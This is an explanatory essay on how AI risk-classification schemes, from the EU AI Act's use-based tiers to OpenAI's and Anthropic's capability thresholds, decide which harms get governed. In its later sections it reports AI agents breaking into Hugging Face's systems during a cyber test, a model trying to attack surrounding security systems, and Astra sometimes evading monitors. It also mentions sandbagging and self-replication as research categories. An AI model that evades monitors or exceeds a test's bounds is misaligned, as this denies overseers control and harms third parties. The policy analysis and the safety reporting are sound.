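# How the choice of risk-sorting scheme decides which AI harms get governed

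## What a risk-sorting scheme is and what it triggers

A risk-sorting scheme is a set of categories for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), together with any duties that apply when a system or harm falls into one of them. Governments, AI companies and researchers have written many such schemes, which start from different features of the technology. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, starts from what people use a system for. Several AI companies start from the dangerous things a model can do. Academic lists mostly sort by type of harm or by cause, and courts ask which party is responsible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary process that organisations can use to identify their own risks, without a fixed list. The same harm can therefore carry strict duties under one scheme and none under another.

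### Harm, hazard and risk

The vocabulary comes mostly from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually cite as Guide 51, was written by two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces many international standards on product risk back to it. In this tradition, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A frayed cable is a hazard anywhere, but it poses far more risk in a nursery than in a locked cupboard.

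*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) applies the same two terms to a language model, a kind of AI that produces text. The hazard is biased output that harms some groups more than others. The risk is a grade, such as "critical", that the assessor assigns based on how likely that output is to hurt people and how badly.

Writers on AI define "hazard" in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, counts any event or activity that could cause harm as a hazard. Guide 51 calls the event itself a "hazardous event", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likens hazardous events to what AI safety researchers call threat models. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) prefers "risk source" to "hazard" and notes that risk sources lie causally upstream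 of harms. A sorting scheme can therefore group the sources or the harms, and the two groupings will not match.

The main disagreement is over what counts as harm. Guide 51 limits it to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. The oil drillers' trade association uses the same wording in its lexicon entry, IADC's *Harm*, which it takes from a standard on offshore platforms. This definition works well for offshore platforms but poorly for a biased hiring program, because a person who is denied a job interview has suffered neither an injury nor damage to property.

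*Article 3* of the AI Act defines risk almost exactly as Guide 51 does, but none of its 68 definitions covers harm. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) proposed defining harm as any adverse effect on health, safety and fundamental rights, though it notes that there are competing concepts of risk. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* goes further and includes any "negative social development" that deprives people of something of value. A narrower definition that left out fundamental rights would exclude discrimination before anyone wrote a scheme's first category.

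### The parts of a scheme

A complete scheme has five parts. The basis of sorting is the first feature used to sort, and the categories are the resulting groups. The threshold is the line that a system, company or harm must cross before a duty applies. The responsible party is whoever must then act, and the duty is what they must do.

Canada's rule for automated decisions in its federal government has all five parts, as *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes. The basis is use, since the rule covers federal projects that automate a decision about people. The responsible party is the department running the project, which must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation before releasing any code. The answers produce a score, and score thresholds place the project in one of four categories, Levels I to IV.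 The duty at Level I is basic documentation. At Level IV, which includes parole decisions, the department needs outside peer review, a human who can override the system and a new certification every year.

A threshold does not have to be a score. Under the AI Act, a system is mostly classed as high-risk because its intended use appears on a legal list, and that classification carries strict duties. Company safety policies usually set a capability threshold, a described level of model ability that obliges the developer to add safeguards. Most systems meet neither kind of threshold. According to *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the vast majority of AI applications, such as email spam filters, pose no particular risk and face minimal rules or none.

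### Describing and triggering

Many risk-sorting schemes describe risks without requiring anyone to act on them. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) counts 1,725 risks in the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drawn from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks, but listing a risk there creates no duty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise presents itself as "not prescriptive about what should be done". A scheme governs directly only if it attaches duties to its categories, as a law does.

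A scheme that only describes harms still has some influence. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of child-related AI incidents, risk taxonomies standardise how people describe bad outcomes, which makes measurement and auditing possible. A legislator can also copy a researcher's category into a statute, but the category creates no duties until someone with the power to impose them acts.

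Company policies and voluntary standards fall between a research list and a law. In a frontier AI safety framework, a developer sets thresholds for its own models and commits to specific safeguards if a model reaches them. The framework creates duties, but the developer writes them for itself. Irigoyen and colleagues class NIST's framework and Singapore's model framework for companies as voluntary. Both recommend actions that no one is obliged to take.

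Even a binding document can cover a harm more or less firmly. Three levels of coverage are worth keeping apart:

- Named: a document mentions the harm. *Recital 57*, in the explanatory preamble to the AI Act, mentions that hiring systems may perpetuate discrimination against "certain age groups".
- Assigned: a document gives some party a duty to act on the harm. The AI Act obliges providers of hiring tools to run a documented risk-management system.
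- Enforced: a penalty or an inspector backs the duty. Canada's Treasury Board can suspend a federal project whose managers ignore the assessment.

The EU AI Act includes the duty on hiring tools and the fines that go with it, but neither applies to such tools yet, so no authority can enforce the duty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027, after delays in drafting technical standards and setting up national oversight. *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*, a guide for recruitment firms from artificialintelligenceact.eu, still gives the old date of 2 August 2026.

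A harm is unowned when neither AI rules nor general law gives any party a duty to prevent or repair it. The example below depends on the inclusion of general law.

### One rejected applicant, sorted six ways

Suppose an employer buys software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The software has learnt from past hiring decisions in which few older people got the job. Although nobody intended it, the software ranks well-qualified applicants in their late fifties near the bottom, and the recruiters, who read only the top of the list, never see them. The table shows how each basis of sorting classifies this case.

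| Basis of sorting | Where the case lands | Does a duty follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Use (EU AI Act) | Recruitment, on the high-risk list | Yes, on provider and deployer, from 2 December 2027 |
| Capability (company safety frameworks) | Below the thresholds | No |
| Type of harm (MIT repository) | Discrimination and toxicity | No |
| Cause (MIT repository) | AI system, unintentional, after deployment | No |
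| Responsible party (US age-discrimination law) | The employer, and possibly the software vendor | Yes, already, through the courts |
| Process with no fixed list (NIST) | Wherever the employer's own review puts it, if the review finds it | No, the process is voluntary |

Under the AI Act, the provider develops the tool, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer, here the employer, uses it. Whether either has obligations depends on a fairly fine distinction. In worked examples from the European Commission, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. A tool that only organises CV information into a searchable database is exempt, as is one that schedules interviews. A system that targets job advertisements at particular users, for instance by age, is also high-risk, so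 the list covers harm to older workers who never hear of a vacancy. The Commission published its wider guidance on this distinction, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), in May.

The capability row is empty because developers write capability thresholds for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and ranking CVs takes no ability of that kind. The software might well run on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. That model might have crossed a threshold for its knowledge of biology, but the resulting safeguards would not protect the applicant.

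A lost interview is easy to place in a scheme that sorts risks by harm. MIT's category covers it, but Shelby and colleagues have a more exact one called allocative harm, in which a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly. This is one of their five types of harm, which appear in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025).

Sorting by cause is less settled. MIT's causal categories record whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Another taxonomy, the Risk Atlas, sorts risks by where in the system they originate, and this one would probably fall under training data. If a recruiter had instead deliberately typed in a maximum age, the cause would be human and intentional, and the software would need a different repair, but the type of harm and the applicant's loss would be the same.

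The row for the responsible party is based on Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. Mobley alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, but according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), it accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly handed it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over pursue their age claims together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal bar for this step as low.

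Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a June 2026 order also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. These rulings settle which claims may go forward, but do not establish that the software discriminated. The statute behind the age claims dates from 1967 and has no category for AI, yet it is the only entry in the table under which somebody has to answer for the harm today.

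NIST's process has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An employer who follows it conscientiously would map who the tool affects, and could then measure rejection rates by age and correct them. That depends on someone thinking to check age. An employer who tests only for differences between men and women would finish the process in good faith, and older applicants would still be at the bottom of the list.

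### What is in dispute

The table suggests that the choice of scheme decides which harms get governed, but the scheme may only record a political decision. Lawmakers who had already resolved to act on unfair hiring would choose a scheme that covers it. There is some evidence for this second reading. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues compared government rules from the EU, the US and China with the policies of 16 companies and extracted 314 risk categories. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) summarises that work and reports that the government categories reflect national priorities and the company categories reflect business ones. One could still argue that the scheme matters in its own right, because categories are more specific than priorities. Few politicians have a view on whether software that files CVs differs from software that ranks them, yet the law draws that line and an employer's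 duties depend on it. To settle the question, we would need to know whether the same government, with the same priorities but a different basis of sorting, would have governed different harms.

Older law can cover harms that AI rules leave out. In the Workday case, it imposed a duty that no AI rule had, so critics' frequent assumption that nobody is responsible for such harms is not always true. But hiring is well suited to general law because there is an identifiable victim, an identifiable employer and a statute on exactly this kind of unfairness. General law may offer much less when a harm is spread thinly over many people, or builds up over years with no single event to sue about.

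Researchers also disagree about whether better lists would help. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, which draws on 1,331 incidents, argues that general categories are too coarse for children because a label such as exposure to hazardous content hides grooming, coercive roleplay and the sexualisation of minors. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing applications built on language models, warns against excessive detail and accepts finer distinctions only where they support different remedies. Some finer categories for children could meet that test, since stopping a chatbot from grooming a child plausibly takes different measures from filtering explicit pictures. A shared list, with the same terms in every country and company, might also help auditors and regulators recognise that they are looking at the same problem. But age discrimination in hiring already appears in MIT's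 repository and in the preamble to the AI Act, and neither entry has yet created an enforceable duty that protects the applicant in the example.

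## The case for sorting by use, as in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, because the same technique can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Predictive maintenance software, which forecasts when a machine will break down, saves a factory money on repairs, and a wrong forecast there usually has minor consequences. The same software on a wind turbine may affect the electricity supply. Similarly, a program that plans work shifts around expected customer numbers treats employees alike, but one that plans them around employees' own characteristics may treat some of them unfairly. These examples come from *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit. Its reviewers thought strict duties were more likely to apply to the turbine software and the planner that uses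 employees' characteristics than to their counterparts. A single rule for all predictive maintenance would be too strict for the factory or too lax for the turbine.

On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission also points out that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a person who misses out on a job or a public benefit may be unable to tell whether the system treated them unfairly. The Commission considers existing law insufficient to deal with this, but accepts that most AI systems pose little or no risk. Duties should therefore be heavy where a mistake can damage someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, and light or absent elsewhere. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 accordingly describe the high-risk category as "limited and proportionate".

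Sorting by use is also practical. A company usually knows what a product is for before building it, so it can work out its duties while the design is still easy to change. The categories also go out of date slowly, since a CV-ranking tool stays in the same category when its maker replaces the model.

### The four tiers

Article 5 bans nine practices outright:

- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
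- social scoring
- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime
- indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV to build face-recognition databases
- recognising emotions at work or in education
- using biometrics to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement
- generating intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material

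Several of these bans depend on the setting. Software that reads emotions from faces is generally illegal in offices and schools. Elsewhere it counts as high-risk, but its maker may still sell it. The scraping ban is unusual because it targets a way of building a database.

The high-risk tier sits below the bans, and Article 6 gives two ways for a system to enter it. The product-safety route covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as AI in surgical robots, but only if the legislation on that product also requires an outside body to assess it. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) counts 20 pieces of EU product legislation that can bring a system in this way.

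The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The annex names particular uses within each area, so a system is not high-risk merely because it works in one of them. Under biometrics, for instance, the European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) includes systems that identify people at a distance but leaves out those that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The list therefore covers a camera that picks faces out of a crowd but not a gate that checks a traveller against their own passport, even though the two may use very similar software.

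The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, look for bias in its data, keep technical documentation, run a quality-management system and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers have lighter duties. A system stays in the high-risk tier even when a person makes the final decision, as with the CV ranker that recruiters can override. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* that human involvement does not change what a system is for, and that human oversight is one of the duties that high-risk status brings.

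Article 50 sets transparency duties for a third group of systems. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as artificial. Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones, so both sets would cover a chatbot that interviews job applicants. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, two weeks after the Commission published guidelines on them (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

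Every other AI system falls into a low-risk tier with almost no duties, though the Act encourages providers of these systems to follow good practice voluntarily. All providers and deployers, including those in this tier, must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, weakened this duty, which previously required companies to ensure that staff were AI-literate. Other law, such as data protection, applies in every tier.

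### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system can match a use in Annex III and still avoid high-risk status. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes its four conditions, any one of which can be enough. The system must be intended to do one of the following:

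- perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data
- improve the result of work a person has already finished, such as polishing the wording of a report
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, such as flagging that a teacher's marks are harsher than usual
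- prepare for an assessment, such as translating documents before a caseworker reads them

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, for example by predicting how well they would do a job. Most software that scores individuals therefore does not qualify for it.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, which the law firm Freshfields describes as a self-declaration. Before selling the system, the provider must write down its assessment and register the system in a public EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Omnibus shortened the form but kept the registration requirement. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that the draft guidelines also call for a narrow reading of the four conditions. A provider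 cannot easily split a product into exempt pieces. According to Freshfields, when several AI agents work together towards a high-risk purpose, only a genuinely separable component that does purely procedural or preparatory work may be exempt.

### How well real systems can be sorted

In the 2021 impact assessment that accompanied the first draft of the Act, the Commission estimated that only 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, tested that draft on a list of German AI products and projects. They found that about 30% would face some regulation, though they warned that the list was not representative. The work also needed more than one kind of expert, since the computer scientists and the lawyer on the team each spotted high-risk cases that the other had missed.

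appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) had a larger problem with unclear cases. It applied the drafts then under negotiation to more than 100 systems used by companies, putting 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in the low-risk tier and leaving 40% undecided. The high-risk share could therefore have been anything from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included systems in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, where misclassification matters a great deal. These figures are a weak guide to the law as it now stands, because the classification did not account for the Article 6(3) exemption and most of the systems came from industry.

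The 2026 startup study used the final text. The institute collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites of 628 German startups, had five language models vote on the right risk tier for each, and had two reviewers check the results. Of the 559 startups it could classify, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, 26.3% had transparency duties but no high-risk use, and 48.3% had neither. The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI startups.

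That conclusion compares two different quantities. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, whereas the institute labelled a whole startup high-risk if any one of its uses was, and the startups had about four uses each. If high-risk uses were scattered among startups at random, about 18% of startups would have at least one if 5% of applications were high-risk, and about 34% would if 10% were. The observed 25.4% lies between these figures, so it does not contradict the Commission's estimate. High-risk uses probably cluster in the same firms, which would make the true share of applications higher than this calculation implies. However, the institute did not apply the Article 6(3) exemption, which would lower the share by removing some systems from the tier.

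The institute could not classify 69 of the startups. One sold software that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries, which might be high-risk, but only if it performed a safety function. Another tracked human movement on video for sports organisations and medical clinics, and its website did not make clear whether the system could identify individuals. In both cases the reviewers understood the technique but lacked the details about use on which the law depends. A provider would have those details, so it should be able to classify its own system more easily than an outsider could.

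Schnitzer and colleagues tested whether providers' own staff can classify AI systems under the Act. They built a web tool that turns the Act into a sequence of questions, and 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff tried it on AI systems. Eleven did so while the researchers watched, and only half of those who later answered a question about confidence felt confident using the tool without help. The other 67 worked alone, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions. The most common complaint in their comments was about whether product law requires an outside assessment, a question that requires knowledge of legislation most engineers have never read. Participants also struggled with the term "safety component", which the Act defined differently from some product laws. People with a clear, single-purpose system found the exercise easier than people whose system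 did many things. The study measured difficulty and confidence, but did not establish how many of the 67 reached the right answer.

Guidance that might have helped arrived late. The Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines on high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out on 19 May, with comments open until 23 July (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The draft gives practical examples for each listed use, the kind of support participants in the Schnitzer study valued most. It is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

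### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus's most important effect on the tiers was to move the start of the high-risk duties. Members of the European Parliament approved the Omnibus in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
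| Ninth ban, on intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but some providers of content generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

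The late technical standards behind the delay matter because a company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duty. Without standards, it has to guess what will satisfy an inspector. The two standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The new start dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if some standards are missing.

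Exam scoring, credit scoring and hiring tools remain on the high-risk list, but their providers have sixteen months longer than planned to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Some systems may never have to meet them. According to the draft guidelines of May 2026, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before 2 August 2026 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for a private employer's existing CV ranker if its design stays the same.

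The Omnibus also narrowed the product-safety route. The new definition of "safety component" covers only systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so AI that merely improves convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies, even inside a regulated product. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct reach. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected that machines whose failure could hurt people would fall outside AI supervision (Koever, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, 2026). The Commission can write equivalent safety requirements into machinery law instead (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). If it does, makers of AI for machinery will have duties under that law, but until then BEUC's objection has some force.

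### Objections and replies

Defenders of a fixed list say its limits are deliberate. Modulos, a vendor of compliance software, quotes the Commission's draft as calling Annex III "an exhaustive list" meant to avoid "unnecessary regulatory burdens" on most systems in the listed areas. A company can check the list to see whether its use is covered. Critics argue that the drafters can name only the uses they thought of, but the Commission must review the list every year and can add uses to it.

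The Omnibus itself supports the critics, because it leaves a use off the high-risk list that lawmakers knew could cause harm. Its preamble warns that biased tools for assessing applications for public permits and licences, which are outside the high-risk tier, can shut certain groups out of public services. Lawmakers allowed providers and deployers of these tools to process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct the bias. But they did not add the tools to Annex III, so the high-risk rules do not require anyone to look for it.

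Self-classification gives the decision to the party that saves money by answering "not high-risk". The reply is that the provider knows the product best and must put its reasons in writing, where inspectors can examine them. Requiring a regulator to approve every classification would also need staff that member states have been slow to put in place. But the registration requirement covers only providers who accept that their system matches a listed use and then claim the exemption. A provider who wrongly decides that its system matches no listed use registers nothing, so inspectors may never hear of the system. The Schnitzer study suggests that some of these mistakes will be honest.

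Companies and some lawyers make the opposite criticism, that the Act overregulates the uses it lists. The legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changes were "more cosmetic than real". A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that compliance would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year. The appliedAI Institute found that startups' median total funding ranged from roughly €1.4 million to €2.4 million across the tiers, so compliance could take between a tenth and a fifth of what a typical startup has raised. The cost estimate predates the Act's final text, though, and the institute considers such costs hard to predict.

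In reply, the Act's defenders can point to measures that already reduce the burden. Article 6(3) exempts minor tools, the narrower definition of a safety component exempts others, and small companies may supply simpler documentation. These measures help companies with borderline products but do little for a company that builds a CV ranker. It will still face the full duties in December 2027, as Raposo's complaint that they were only delayed implies. Whether those duties are excessive depends on how many unfair rejections they prevent, which no one can measure before they apply.

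General chatbots are the hardest case for sorting by use. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A chatbot can draft poems, summarise contracts and rank CVs, so it has no single purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user defines the purpose in such cases and may take on the provider's duties.

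The draft guidelines put more responsibility on the company selling the chatbot. If that company markets the chatbot for almost any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the Commission will treat it as high-risk. A line in the terms of service forbidding recruitment is not enough if the advertising shows the chatbot sorting applicants. If the company clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials, an employer who uses the chatbot to rank CVs has changed its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties.

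This does make someone responsible in every case, which answers part of the objection, but it works poorly for both parties. A strict reading makes many general chatbots high-risk because of things most of their users never do, which undercuts the idea that duties should follow the setting. Where the seller has excluded the use, a small employer may have to document and test a system it did not build and cannot inspect. The Act does not rely on use alone for this technology, because during the negotiations the Council and the Parliament added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, with duties that depend on what a model can do.

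## The case for sorting by dangerous capability, as company scaling policies do

A capability-based scheme sorts models first by what they can do, regardless of who uses them or why. This suits general-purpose models, which have no single intended use to classify. Someone who wants help growing a dangerous pathogen can present the request as ordinary laboratory work, and someone who steals a model will ignore its maker's terms of service. A model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous even while its developer is still testing it, before it has customers or deployers.

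The main argument for sorting AI risks by dangerous capability is the severity of the harm some capabilities could cause. Most AI errors harm a limited number of people at a time, and developers, courts or regulators can step in once they notice a pattern. A few capabilities could let one person, or one malfunctioning system, kill thousands before anyone reacts. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, starts from the premise that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm.

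A developer can also test for these abilities before release by giving the model tasks that a hacker or weapon-maker would need help with, but nobody can observe how millions of people will use a product until they have it.

A short list also makes sense because safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A company that spread such efforts over hundreds of risks would probably guard against each one poorly. When OpenAI revised its list, it promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

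### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the framework in December 2023 and its second version in April 2025. Under the second version, it tracks a capability only if the resulting risk passes five tests:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path by which frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, would enable severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
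- Severe: the harm could be death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: the same attacker could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible remedy exists.

The CV ranker's bias against older applicants is easy to measure, but it fails most of the other tests. One employer's biased tool does not injure thousands of people, employers discriminated by age long before 2021, and a court can order compensation.

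Three capabilities currently meet OpenAI's criteria for what it calls Tracked Categories. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while one at the Critical threshold opens an unprecedented route.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a threat without human intervention |
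| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

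At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and, for biology and cybersecurity, add safeguards against misuse before release. High cyber capability also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour if OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. At the Critical level, the safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

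The framework also has five Research Categories, for capabilities that fail at least one test but might contribute to severe harm later. They include a model's ability to replicate itself and acquire resources, to undermine its safeguards, and to "sandbag", or perform worse in a safety test than in real conditions. OpenAI studies these capabilities but sets no High or Critical levels for them. Some can still add duties for a model that has crossed a threshold in another category. For example, if a model with High cyber capability can also carry out a long attack without human direction, OpenAI must document safeguards against the model acting harmfully by itself.

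OpenAI tests whether a model has crossed a threshold by running automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper evidence such as laboratory studies or outside evaluations. The group then reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A committee of the company's board oversees these decisions. Outsiders can supply evidence but have no vote.

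### What a Critical rating triggered

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. Although it had not yet established that Astra crossed the threshold, it introduced isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever Astra acted as an agent, so that staff could interrupt risky activity.

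*Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence OpenAI gathered over the next three weeks. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it got from an ordinary account to full control. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of these flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it also tested Astra on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

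On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, initially limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

The episode supports the case for capability thresholds, because a definition written more than a year earlier led a company to restrict its own work on a valuable product. But part of the slowdown was a two-week pause in certain training, which OpenAI began after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to an unreleased model other than Astra. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the model behind the break-in did not have that rating. The break-in also happened during the kind of test meant to find dangerous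 abilities safely.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI carried out the halt its framework requires. The company never stopped all development of Astra. It paused work that fell short of the new controls, continued training on a smaller scale and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Arguably, the new controls were the required specification, so OpenAI met the condition for resuming. But the 2025 framework does not define a Critical standard of protection, so outsiders have little to check this against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already called the lower, High standard "super vague" because it was unclear how much assurance would be enough.

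The published results for the safeguards are mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks" (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where OpenAI tempted the models to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than Sol's. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when instructed to. The monitoring that OpenAI added because of the model's abilities may therefore become less reliable as those abilities grow.

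In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it announced plans to "evolve" the document, but it rated GPT-6.2 Astra under the existing thresholds. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 17 November, still uses the same three Tracked Categories. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both new models, Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra High for self-improvement.

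### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the equivalent document from the company that makes the Claude models. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, has four thresholds:

- Known weapons: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage.
- New weapons: the model can replace the scarce world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19.
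- Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on a system that has access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

Sorting by capability still requires some information about use, because the misalignment threshold depends on both. The same model could fall below that threshold as a writing assistant and cross it inside an AI company's training systems. Anthropic therefore labels the list "capability or usage" thresholds.

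None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers help with cyberattacks. A model with Astra's hacking skills would be Critical under OpenAI's framework, but those skills alone would not make it cross any Anthropic threshold. Hacking could still matter under the misalignment threshold if a system might use it for sabotage. Anthropic must also explain in each of its regular Risk Reports how it chose the risks it assessed, so it can examine cyberattacks there without a dedicated threshold. Companies that sort risks by dangerous capability can still end up with different lists, because each decides which capabilities to include and how bad an outcome must be to count.

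Anthropic also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause catastrophe. It expects this to require security roughly at SL4, a demanding level defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published Risk Reports, but does not promise to reach SL4.

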